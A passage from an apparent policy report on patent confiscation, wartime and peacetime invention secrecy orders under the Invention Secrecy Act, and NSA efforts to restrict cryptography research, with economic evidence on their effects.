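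German firms had deliberately left some necessary details out of their patents. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but omitted which catalysts the company used and how it prepared them. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. If a company keeps an AI method as a trade secret, other firms may not even have a patent to start from.

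The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American equipment along with its patents but still could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody who remained knew how to run the machines.

Du Pont had more help than most firms. In 1916 Herbert Levinstein's British firm agreed to share its methods for making indigo with it, including what it had learned from a confiscated German plant in Britain. Even so, Du Pont's first batches came out green, and it took several years to get the process right. The 1920 recession then forced it to cut its dye research staff by more than half.

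In its suit, the government said that American makers, working under wartime licences, were meeting 90% of the country's dyestuff needs before the war ended. Yet in late 1919 they could make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. Both figures could be right if the makers were producing a few common dyes in bulk and took much longer to learn to make the rest.

Du Pont's own patents also suggest that making the licensed products helped firms invent. In subclasses where Du Pont had a licence, it obtained about 0.095 more patents a year after 1918. Where only other firms had licences, the gain was about a quarter of that. Moser and Voena caution that Du Pont may have picked licences to fit research it had already planned, so the comparison does not prove that making the products caused the later inventions.

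Emigrating scientists could bring know-how that was missing from the patents. After the Nazi government began dismissing scientists in April 1933, many of them moved to the United States. Moser and Voena traced the careers of 62 dismissed scientists and found that 32 eventually reached America. The rise began before these scientists arrived, but they may account for some of the gain in the late 1930s.

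### The effect on German inventors

If losing patents discouraged research, German inventors should have turned away from the fields where Americans had taken licences. Baten and colleagues looked for such a retreat in 79,591 chemical patents that Germany's own patent office granted on applications from 1900 to 1930. They divided chemistry into 212 fields, of which 101 included a patent licensed in the United States. In those 101 fields, German inventors' applications rose from 10.77 a year before 1919 to 16.49 afterwards. In the other fields they barely changed, from 5.05 to 5.54. The difference between the two changes is

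(16.49 − 10.77) − (5.54 − 5.05) = 5.23

Some of this growth might reflect new science or rising demand, which would also attract foreign inventors. After allowing for foreign patenting in each field, Baten and colleagues put the effect at 2.97 patents a year, a 28% rise. They also checked whether companies were just filing more patents of little value. German owners had to pay a yearly fee that rose from 50 marks to 700, so they tended to drop patents that earned them little. Among patents that owners kept for at least five years, the rise was 17%.

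The firms that had lost patents took part in this increase. Fifty German firms, led by Bayer and BASF, had owned most of the licensed patents. Compared with other German firms, they nearly doubled their rate of patenting in the affected fields. That estimate depends partly on how Baten and colleagues divided the later patents of IG Farben, the combine that the largest firms formed at the end of 1925. In the data up to 1924, the increase was 35%.

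Baten and colleagues think the threat of competition drove the rise. A company with a safe monopoly gains little from an invention that replaces its own product, but one that expects rivals may invent to stay ahead of them. In line with this, American inventors applied for more German patents in the licensed fields after 1918 and for fewer elsewhere.

Among German firms that had lost no patents of their own, the average number active in a licensed field also rose, from 2.29 to 3.90. Baten and colleagues count this as added competition, but their explanation does not easily account for it. The licences went to Americans and covered American patents, so they did not make it easier for a new German firm to enter the field at home. These fields may have been attracting inventors for other reasons.

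The study by Baten and colleagues is better evidence that the seizure did not cause a collapse in German invention than that it caused the increase. In azo dyes, the field with by far the most licensed patents, German patenting fell after 1918, which they attribute to the industry's excess capacity once wartime orders stopped. They also report that the effect was strongest in fields where a few firms had held most of the patents, which would support competition as the explanation. But the largest estimate, for fields somewhat more concentrated than average, could easily be due to chance, and the estimate for the most concentrated tenth of fields was negative.

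### How far the findings travel

German firms kept their German patents when they lost their American ones, so they could go on inventing for their home market even if they expected little from the United States. If the American government forced an American company to license its patents, the company might lose exclusivity in its largest market, which would reduce its reward for research much more than the German firms' loss reduced theirs.

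Moser and Voena infer from German inventors' quick return to patenting in the United States that the seizure did little to discourage them. Germans received 259 American chemical patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. In the licensed subclasses, however, they received 103 in both 1911 and 1930, while their total in all other chemical subclasses rose from 156 to 250. These are single years, and stronger American rivals may have held the Germans back, but the figures are consistent with some deterrence in the licensed subclasses.

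American chemists were also far behind the Germans in 1919, and much of the later gain may have come from using the licensed patents to catch up. Companies already close to the leader would have less to learn from its patents, so the 20% rise is a poor guide to what they would gain.

The biggest difficulty in applying these findings to a permanent policy is that the seizure happened once, in response to a war. German firms could reasonably treat it as bad luck that said little about the future. Suppose that research costs a company 10 million dollars and returns 15 million with an exclusive patent, but only 8 million under a compulsory licence. If the company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a licence, the expected return is

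0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 8 = 14.3 million

and the research is worth doing. At a three-in-four chance the expected return drops to 9.75 million, less than the research costs. Once the invention exists, though, a government can always gain by spreading it, because the company has already spent the money. Companies that understand this may doubt any promise to use the power sparingly. Baten and colleagues accept the point, and conclude that compulsory licensing can promote invention only if governments can credibly reserve it for exceptional emergencies.

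Patent counts would also be a poor measure of whether a standing power was doing harm. A company that expected to lose its exclusive rights could keep inventing but stop applying for patents, in which case the counts would exaggerate the loss of invention. Or it could keep patenting but omit the crucial step, as BASF did, and the counts would not fall even though rivals were learning less from each patent.

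## Secrecy orders on American inventions in the Second World War

During the Second World War the American government used its patent system to stop American techniques from spreading, whereas after the First it had used confiscated German patents to spread techniques. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders between 1940 and 1945, then lifted most of them within a few months at the end of the war. The economist Daniel Gross used that release to assess whether the secrecy had worked and how much harm it had done.

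### How an invention became secret

Congress passed Public Law 700 on 1 July 1940, while the United States was still neutral. If disclosure of an invention might harm public safety or defence, the law let the Commissioner of Patents impose a secrecy order for as long as he thought the national interest required. Unlike the similar power of 1917, it also applied in peacetime.

In December 1941, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, two inventors applied for a patent on a new polymer and assigned their rights to the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company. An application like theirs went to one of the Patent Office's 65 examining divisions. If the division's chief examiner thought it related to national defence, he passed it to a special office, later called the War Division. Reviewers from four agencies worked there: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War,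 and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid companies and universities to do war research. If any of the four recommended secrecy, the Patent Office ordered it.

A reviewer at the War Production Board said that he judged inventions by whether they had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. Gross thinks that officials generally avoided issuing orders without compelling reasons, but military files suggest a looser standard. According to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House Committee on Government Operations report that drew on those files, the Commissioner complained in October 1941 that the Army and Navy were recommending secrecy too rarely. An Army lawyer agreed, arguing that one patent issued by mistake could do more damage than a hundred applications held back unwisely. The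 military reviewers then made it their policy to impose secrecy when in doubt. Even so, reviewers restricted only about a quarter of the applications they evaluated from 1941 and about 40% of those from 1945.

Pittsburgh Plate Glass learned of its order from a standard letter, which offered no means of appeal. The company could keep arguing its case with the examiner, but once he was ready to approve its claims, the Patent Office would withhold the patent. If the company disclosed the invention, it could lose its patent rights. Under an amendment from August 1941, anyone who knowingly broke an order also risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It also barred inventors from seeking foreign patents on any American invention without permission. Until then, inventors could get around the law by filing abroad before officials in Washington acted.

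The letter also suggested that the company offer its invention to the government. An owner who did so and obeyed the order could sue for payment if the government used the invention and eventually granted the patent. This right did not cover losses from the secrecy itself, so a company could not sue if the government never used its invention. The Secretaries of War and the Navy could agree to pay for losses from secrecy, but they did not have to.

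Orders were less strict for inventors who worked for the military. The United States Patent Office's *Secrecy Order* on a cipher machine by William Friedman and Frank Rowlett, two Army cryptologists, came with a permit. It let them explain the machine to officials who needed to know about it for their work, and to the minimum necessary number of people "of known loyalty and discretion" who were helping to make it for the government. In December 1943 an official at the Petroleum Administration wrote that many owners of secret applications were licensing them and presumably collecting royalties. He worried that the orders were extending the owners' monopolies, because a patent's seventeen-year term began only when the office granted it.

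Secrecy orders were harder to lift than to impose. All four agencies had to agree to lift one, which could take two to six months, and an OSRD official observed that their natural tendency was to "play it safe". An order could also threaten an owner's rights abroad. National Cash Register stood to lose its British rights in an invention unless it pursued a patent application there, which its American secrecy order forbade.

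### The scale of the programme and the release of 1945

Army lawyers counted 11,182 secrecy orders up to mid-June 1945, while the Secretary of Commerce put the total at over 12,000. On Gross's estimate of 11,200, the Patent Office restricted about one in 25 patent applications filed during the war. The annual share was much higher in some fields, peaking at 71% in cryptography, 62% in synthetic resins and rubber, and 61% in radar. In nine of the ten most affected patent classes, orders covered more than half the applications in at least one year. The shares for fields and classes count only applications that eventually became patents. According to the Secretary of Commerce, most of the inventions also had civilian uses.

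On 30 August 1945, three days before Japan formally surrendered, a new Commissioner, Casper Ooms, met the agencies, and they agreed that he would lift every order on 30 November unless an agency asked for an exception. Even some of the officials who ran the programme had doubts about continuing it in peacetime, because they feared that it would drive invention underground and slow technical progress.

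The House Committee on Government Operations reports that the November release lifted 6,575 orders and left 799 in force at the end of the year, most of them on atomic energy. Officials wanted to keep a few other inventions secret. For example, an OSRD adviser recommended keeping a coating that hid objects from radar secret because German scientists had tried to make one and fallen well short. He also saw no immediate commercial use for it.

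### What the release date makes it possible to compare

Gross searched the agencies' archives and identified 8,475 applications with secrecy orders, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret long after the war.

He measured follow-on invention by counting citations, which are a later patent's references to earlier patents on closely related inventions. A simple comparison of secret patents with others would be misleading, because officials had chosen important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations than other patents of the same class and year. The average patent received 4.6.

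Because the orders were lifted together in November 1945, Gross could make a better comparison, between early and late secret patents. An invention from 1940 might stay secret for years, whereas one from the spring of 1945 could stay secret for only a few months. On average, an order delayed the grant of a patent by two and a half years for applications filed in 1940 and by about ten months for those filed in 1943. For 1945 the delay was too small to distinguish from zero. If officials chose equally important inventions throughout the war, a difference between the early and late patents should reflect how long the secrecy lasted. Gross found no sign that the standard became stricter. As a placebo group, he used some 13,000 patents that had been evaluated but not restricted.

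The filing date of an application only roughly indicates how long its secrecy order lasted. Among secret applications whose review forms survive, those filed in 1940 had waited more than two years for evaluation, while those filed in 1942 had waited about six months. Both groups therefore came under orders around the start of 1943, on average, and stayed under them for similar periods. Most of the variation in the length of orders comes from applications filed in 1943 or later.

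### The loss of follow-on invention

The clearest effect appears among owners without OSRD research contracts. Of the patents they had applied for in 1940, the secret ones were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to receive a citation than those that officials had evaluated and left alone. Of those from 1945, the secret ones were 6.4 points more likely to receive one, as one would expect of important inventions. The difference between the two gaps is

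6.4 − (−6.5) = 12.9 percentage points

Gross describes this as nearly 15%, which is correct as a proportion, since 86% of all the patents in this group received at least one citation and 12.9 is 15% of 86. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 22 points.

Two further results suggest that secrecy caused the gap by keeping information from other inventors. Orders had no detectable effect on how often owners cited their own earlier patents, which they already knew about. The pattern also did not appear in the placebo group.

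Among OSRD contractors, Gross found no effect on citations. These contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may explain the difference. But they owned between 60% and 80% of the secret patents in each year of the war, so for most of the restricted inventions there is no sign that secrecy reduced later work. When Gross combined both groups, the gap between 1940 and 1945 shrank to 3 points and was no longer distinguishable from chance. The effect was also limited to whether a patent received its first one or two citations. Gross could not detect any effect on whether a patent became highly cited, so others may have built on the most fruitful inventions despite the secrecy.

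Where secrecy reduced follow-on invention, the reduction was temporary. Secret patents from 1945 were 23 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a patent filed three years later. The gap was 19 points for patents filed four years later and was no longer statistically detectable after five years. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. Other inventors still built on the secret techniques, but they started later.

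The citation records are weakest in these years. The Patent Office began printing citations on patents only in February 1947, so citations from patents granted before then are missing from the count. This affects patents from 1940 much more than those from 1945. Gross compared patents of the same class and year, which helps because the gap affects secret and open patents alike. But many inventions from 1943, three years after the 1940 patents, built on earlier work and have no recorded citations to it.

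He therefore ran a second test that did not depend on citations. He listed word roots that first appeared in a patent title during the war, such as "semiconductor", and counted how many later patents had the same root in their titles. Among owners without OSRD contracts, roots from secret patents of 1940 spread less than other new roots, but those from secret patents of 1943 and 1944 did not show the same effect. The result supports the citation evidence, although fewer than a hundred of the new roots came from secret patents.

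Total patenting in the most restricted fields grew quickly before and after the war, with a dip from 1946 to 1948 that may just reflect the end of military research. Gross concludes that the secrecy orders' total effect on invention may have been limited, but he had no suitable group of unaffected fields for comparison.

### Firms that left the restricted fields

Gross also asked whether firms returned to the fields where they had received secrecy orders. For each field, he calculated the share of a firm's wartime applications that officials had restricted. He then compared the firm's chance of patenting in that field after the war with its record in the early 1930s. The table shows how many percentage points that chance changed for each ten-point increase in the restricted share.

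| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Without OSRD contracts | −4.0 | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −6.7 | −6.5 | −4.0 |
| With OSRD contracts | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

The losses fell on small firms and firms without a government research contract, and they were still visible fifteen years after the war. For contractors, the losses were too small to distinguish from zero. Some firms stopped patenting altogether. A small company with one line of research had little else to turn to when the government suppressed its results, and without a military customer it could not earn money from them.

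Other explanations could account for part of this decline. Gross included only firms with at least one order, so a firm with one wartime application in a field has a restricted share of 100%, while a firm with twenty applications and one order has a share of 5%. Firms that were already losing interest in a field would thus tend to have high shares, and many of them might have left anyway. The same arithmetic applies to contractors, but their patenting did not fall, which is some evidence against this explanation. Among small firms, the estimate is already negative for 1935–39, before any orders existed, but it is too imprecise to show that a decline had begun.

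It is also unclear whether the firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross argues that if they had switched to trade secrets, large firms should have reacted most, and they did not. He therefore leans towards a real cut in research. Firms may not have come back because they had moved their staff and equipment to other work. They may also have feared new orders, since Congress made the secrecy power permanent in 1951.

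Evidence on sales comes from the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical maker. Gross searched five editions of the catalogue for 572 word roots for chemicals and processes that were new to patent titles during the war. Of the 527 roots from open patents, 50 appeared in the 1944 edition and 59 in the 1946 edition. Of the 45 from secret patents, none appeared in 1944 and one in 1946. At the rate for open patents, four or five would have appeared each time. By the 1955–56 edition, six of the 45 appeared, close to the normal rate.

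This suggests that the orders kept products off the market until some time after the war, but the numbers are small. When Gross allowed for one-letter scanning errors in the catalogues, the effect faded for word roots, though not for whole words. Most of the missing words came from other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to license or buy those inventions. Customers may also have found substitutes, in which case the orders harmed the inventors more than they harmed the public.

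### Whether the secrets held

The orders were meant to keep information from the enemy, and Gross found signs that they kept it out of public view. He tracked the new words from patent titles in the full text of other patents and in the books Google has scanned, for each year from 1935 to 1955. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in either source, relative to their earlier use, than words from open ones. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed high. After the war, their frequency in books rose by about 0.4 uses per million words more than that of other new words, a large difference given that the average for all the words over the whole period was 0.2. Words from the placebo group showed no such jump in books.

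If the secret inventions had been leaking during the war, writers and other inventors should have picked up the vocabulary earlier. The timing fits the release of the inventions well, but secrecy orders were only one of several controls that ended at about the same time. Radar shows how much the other controls mattered. In July 1943 the British and American military chiefs agreed to stop all public discussion of it. The Army told its contractors not to mention radar in advertisements, and its press reviewers refused to clear any publicity or pictures. "Radar" is one of the words that Gross traces to a secret patent, and it became common in books after the war. Because he averaged raw frequencies over a fairly small set of words, a few words that became very common could account for much of the jump in the average.

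The placebo group does not resolve this problem, because the military probably had not classified inventions that reviewers thought harmless either. Gross recognises the overlap. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, a summary of an earlier version of his study, quotes him as crediting the orders only "as part of the security policies in place during the war".

The Patent Office also kept every pending application confidential, whether or not it was under a secrecy order. An ordinary application from 1941 took a little over two years to become a patent, so without an order many of these inventions would have been published during the war. By 1943 the average wait was nearly three years. Most patents applied for that year would have been published after the war anyway, so for them an order mattered mainly because it stopped the owner from publishing, selling or discussing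 the invention before then.

Words in American books are also an indirect measure of what German and Japanese engineers knew. By May 1943 German engineers had reassembled a captured British radar set, and Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had read their report on it. An American secrecy order could not have prevented this, and several countries had also developed radar independently. The coating that hid objects from radar may have been more worth keeping secret, since Germany was working on the same problem with less success. But its developers had worked under OSRD and Navy contracts and the tightest military security, so the patent secrecy order may have added little protection.

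Gross did not try to estimate the harm that the orders prevented. That would require knowing which inventions the enemy would have copied from published patents, how soon it could have used them, and what difference they would have made in battle. Keeping a single radar countermeasure secret might have been worth more than all the lost citations, while thousands of other orders might have protected nothing because the enemy already had the inventions or could not have used them.

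## The Invention Secrecy Act since 1951

Most wartime secrecy orders ended in November 1945, but temporary laws kept the power to issue them in place until Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. According to Gross, the new law kept the wartime restrictions and penalties but limited each order to a renewable term of one year and gave inventors a right of appeal. The House Committee on Government Operations reviewed the Act in 1980 and complained that Congress had never explained why the country needed such a power in peacetime.

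### Who can order secrecy, and on what grounds

Examiners with security clearances at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) check every application against lists of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that in fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under those orders, 200 already carried security markings when they arrived, which usually meant that a government agency or contractor had filed them.

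The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets a lower standard for secrecy when the government has a property interest in the invention, such as full or part ownership. The agency concerned then only has to believe that disclosure "might" harm national security. For a private invention, if the Commissioner of Patents believes that disclosure might do so, the Commissioner opens the application to the defence agencies, and one of them must conclude that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The statute names the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions other bodies have since taken over, and lets the President add more agencies. The Department of Homeland Security was added in 2003.

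The Commissioner must issue a secrecy order when an agency asks for one. The Act does not specify what kind of harm justifies an order or how likely the harm must be. The House Committee on Government Operations called the standard "subjective and absolute", and found that the Pentagon had delegated the decision far down its ranks. The committee gave the example of a wartime Navy paint that kept ships' hulls clean. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer said that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint because they probably couldn't copy it soon, but that a patent application would deserve secrecy because it described the invention in full. Years later the Navy developed a new paint of this kind, patented it without a secrecy order and advertised it for licensing.

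USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest lets the owner file for patents in certain countries and use the technical data widely, as long as no disclosure is an unlawful export. The second applies to classified information, which the owner must handle like any other classified material. The third is a general order for cases that fit neither description, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department.

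The Act also restricts inventors who never receive an order. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States must either get a licence before filing for a patent abroad or wait six months after filing at home. Locke (2019), in *The Invention Secrecy Act*, explains that the Patent Office treats each application as a request for this licence and usually answers on the filing receipt. An owner who files abroad too early can lose the American patent, even if the invention has nothing to do with defence. The office can grant a retroactive licence for an honest error, but in 2017, after five petitions, it refused one for an invention owned by Samsung because the applicant had not shown that it acted promptly.

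Anyone who breaks an order faces the fine and prison term carried over from the wartime law. The Patent Office may also treat the invention as abandoned, which forfeits any claim against the government. An inventor cannot escape an order by dropping the application. The office's position in 1980 was that the order covered the subject matter until an agency agreed to lift it.

### Renewals and appeals

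The one-year limit had little effect for the first 27 years. The Act suspended the limit during a national emergency, and the one President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979. The agencies then had to review each order, and they renewed 3,300. The House Committee on Government Operations found three applications from the 1930s that had been secret since 1947 at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

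An owner who wants an order lifted must first petition the agency that requested it and can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and each time the order ended before the Secretary ruled. The owners may have had good cases, or the agencies may have given way to avoid a ruling. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified, and the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking one. Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, says in the video *Your patent sucks* that an owner still cannot ask a court to lift an order.

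Few owners ask for relief from their secrecy orders. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and twenty to modify one or permit some disclosure, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Many of the owners are agencies or contractors with little reason to object.

### Why compensation is hard to win

Unlike the wartime law, section 183 of the 1951 Act lets an owner claim for damage that the secrecy itself causes, even if the government never uses the invention. Once the Patent Office says it would grant the patent if there were no order, the owner can apply to the agency that requested the order. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest.

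Between 1945 and 1980, owners of inventions under secrecy orders filed 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department, about one for every thousand orders. The department denied ten and settled eight, three before a lawsuit and five during litigation. Congress dealt with another in a private bill, and ten were still pending in 1980, half of them in court. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

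The largest payments the committee described went to big companies whose wartime radar inventions the government had used. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million for past claims in 1961, along with fees for future use. General Electric received $400,000 in 1977 and another $875,000 for a permanent licence. The government also paid $305,000 for using the radar-hiding coating, which it had kept secret until 1959. These sums are a poor guide to what secrecy alone is worth, since Army lawyers told the committee that damage from the secrecy order was often a small part of a settlement.

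An owner who claims compensation for secrecy alone must show what the invention would have earned, even though the order kept it from customers and investors. David Pelton Moore applied for a patent on his rubber-bound explosive in 1955, while the United Mine Workers were interested in financing its production. In March 1956 the invention was placed under a secrecy order that lasted a year. Moore told the committee that the order ended the union's interest because he could no longer explain the invention to anyone who did not already know it. The law firm Sierra IP Law's guide, *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, recounts that in *Constant v. United States* (1980) the Court of Claims accepted lost financing, lost licences and blocked demonstrations as grounds for a claim. The inventor then lost at trial because the evidence of damage was too speculative.

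Defence agencies also argue against paying when the government was the only intended customer and did not use the invention, because the owner then lost nothing. That seems wrong as a general rule, since secrecy may be the reason other officials never learned of the invention. The maker of the radar-absorbing tiles, for example, told the Air Force in 1970 that the restrictions stopped it from informing most of the government's own engineers that the material existed.

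In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court held that section 183 is the only remedy for losses from a secrecy order, so owners cannot rely instead on the Constitution's requirement that the government pay for property it takes. Some claimants do get paid. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in May 2014 over a secrecy order and settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to court papers collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

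### The orders since 2020

The Patent Office counts secrecy orders by fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
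| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The eightfold rise in new orders starts from an unusually low year. Gross counted 1,171 orders between 2005 and 2015, or about 106 a year, and the 2024 figure is still more than three times that average. Secrecy orders are still rare, however. The office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before (USPTO 2026), so the 2024 orders covered roughly one application in 1,300, compared with one in 25 during the Second World War.

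The Navy asked for 168 of the 2024 orders and the Air Force for 113. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews transfers of military technology, asked for 46, up from two the year before. The Army asked for 12, and another nine covered inventions of foreign origin. The remaining eight came from the NSA, the Energy Department, and a category that combines NASA with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Orders on classified inventions rose from 8 to 94 in one year. This may be because more classified research reached the Patent Office, or because the agencies changed how they handle their own applications.

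The last column counts what officials call "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions in which the government has no property interest. They made up 76 of the 674 new orders over the five years, but the annual number varied widely. In fiscal 2018 they made up 43 of 85. Part of the variation may come from how officials classify cases, since sensitive private invention is unlikely to have nearly stopped in 2022, resumed in 2023 and stopped again in 2024. These orders are also the most open to legal challenge. The Federation of American Scientists calls them constitutionally suspect because they restrain the speech of private citizens or businesses in advance, which American courts rarely allow.

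Hansen reports 6,543 orders in force for fiscal 2025 and 18 new orders on private inventors. The total rose by 72, after rising by 316 the year before. The surge of 2024 did not continue, unless the agencies also lifted far more orders than usual.

The total keeps growing because agencies renew almost every order. They lifted 81 orders in the five years to 2024, and none in 2021. That would be reasonable if nearly all the inventions were still dangerous to disclose, but outsiders cannot check, because the inventions are secret and the government has published only a redacted version of its 2009 list of sensitive subjects. Nobody outside the programme can tell how many orders concern AI, or how many protect something that a foreign laboratory already knows. Lifting an order does not always make the invention public. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions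 released in 2018 had become patents, the Patent Office had no record of any that had.

### The proposal to protect economic security

In April 2012, after the idea came up in the House of Representatives, the Patent Office asked the public whether it should also withhold patents to protect "economic security". Gross reports that this meant ensuring that American firms get the full benefit of their research. Under the proposal, the office would not have published economically important applications, which foreign competitors might otherwise copy.

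Patent lawyers and industry groups objected. The Intellectual Property Owners Association warned that inventors would lose access to technical information, and that companies might do less research or avoid the patent system. The American Intellectual Property Law Association pointed out that, under the proposal, a company could not sell a product that revealed how its invention worked. The proposal was also contradictory, because a secrecy order would have taken away the exclusive right through which many companies expect to profit from their research. Congress did not adopt the idea, and the statute still allows secrecy only for national security.

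### The Davida and Nicolai orders

The Act had its most public test in 1978, over two inventions for keeping messages private. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device with the help of a federal research grant, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. That month, three inventors in Seattle, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, applied to patent a cheap scrambler to prevent eavesdropping on telephone and radio conversations. Both applications received secrecy orders around 21 April 1978, at the NSA's request.

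*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists the NSA's reasons for worrying about research on codes outside the government. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, notice weaknesses in the ones they already used, or learn something that endangered American codes. Some American equipment stayed in service for decades, so a single publication could do damage for a long time. But too much secrecy could also leave the country less secure, because businesses were starting to depend on electronic communication and needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage.

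Davida's order did not say why his device was dangerous, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal. He first heard of it by telephone, while students waiting in his office listened. His department might already have sent the technical report to anyone who had asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. Even so, he was supposed to name everyone who had received the material, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it himself.

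The university's chancellor wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the work, but the newspapers moved faster. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* broke the story, the *New York Times* picked it up, and in mid-June Davida received a one-paragraph notice lifting the order. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy so it could keep bugging their telephones. His group's order ended on 11 October, and they received their patent in early 1980.

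Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later told the House Committee on Government Operations that the law was sound but that officials had applied it without enough attention. In Davida's case, he said, a middle-level employee had meant well but tried to enforce a limit that researchers had already passed. The agency's own staff had disagreed over whether Nicolai's scrambler was a threat, and the Act had required a quick decision. Inman added that the inventors' publicists had used the order to advertise the device. His account suggests that the agency had little to gain from suppressing at least one of the inventions, and that the protest worked mainly because the press heard about the orders, which is less likely when a defence contractor owns the invention.

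### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA also had difficulty with researchers who wanted to publish rather than patent. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn a professional society of engineers that a planned symposium on cryptography might break arms export law. The society held the symposium anyway, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to make sure that the universities would defend the speakers. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The government took no action, but the letter and the two secrecy orders left academics suspicious of the agency.

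In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. According to Wallerstein, they first considered making researchers submit all cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. They rejected this partly because they had neither sought nor received security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

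Under the plan they adopted, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the advice.

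Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that the voluntary scheme would become a step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial number in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It found national security problems in two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. That is a good result for a system without penalties, but it is little evidence of how the system would have handled a serious conflict. The NSA was uneasy because journals received manuscripts at the same time it did, so copies were already circulating during its review. It worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might slip through and do severe damage, and it expected the risk to grow as more researchers entered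 the field.

The review later faded, probably because the conditions that had made it workable disappeared. In 1982 the field consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA, which reviewed their papers, understood the subject as well as anyone. Commercial demand for encryption then brought in many more people, with looser ties to the NSA and to each other, and authors could stop sending papers without consequences. By the 1990s the government was relying on export controls to restrain encryption.

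### Research that never reaches the Patent Office

The NSA's director conceded that a secrecy order could not have been imposed if Davida had published in an academic journal. The Act applied to him only because his university wanted a patent. Davida defended seeking a patent by saying that universities use patent income to pay for research. The House Committee on Government Operations thought the law forced independent inventors either to publish without owning their ideas or to apply for a patent and risk confiscation.

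The choice is less stark in practice because American law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after disclosing an invention, as Locke notes, although most other countries do not. A researcher willing to lose most foreign rights can therefore publish first and apply later, when a secrecy order would have little left to protect. The Act most restricts inventors who apply for a patent before telling anyone else about their invention.

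AI developers often do not need to apply for a patent. A company can keep a better training method as a trade secret, and a researcher who wants credit for a result can post a paper online. In either case, the Patent Office has no application to screen, and the Act gives the government no power to order secrecy.

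## Nuclear weapons and the sharing of their safety devices

The Invention Secrecy Act restricts people who apply for patents, but Congress had already imposed broader secrecy on nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them became secret the moment anyone produced it, even if that person had never worked for the government or applied for a patent. The 1954 Act that replaced it kept this rule and also let the government order owners of civilian nuclear patents to license them. In the 1960s, American officials deliberately told the Soviet Union about one safety device, a coded lock against unauthorised use, while keeping weapon designs secret.

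### Information that is secret from birth

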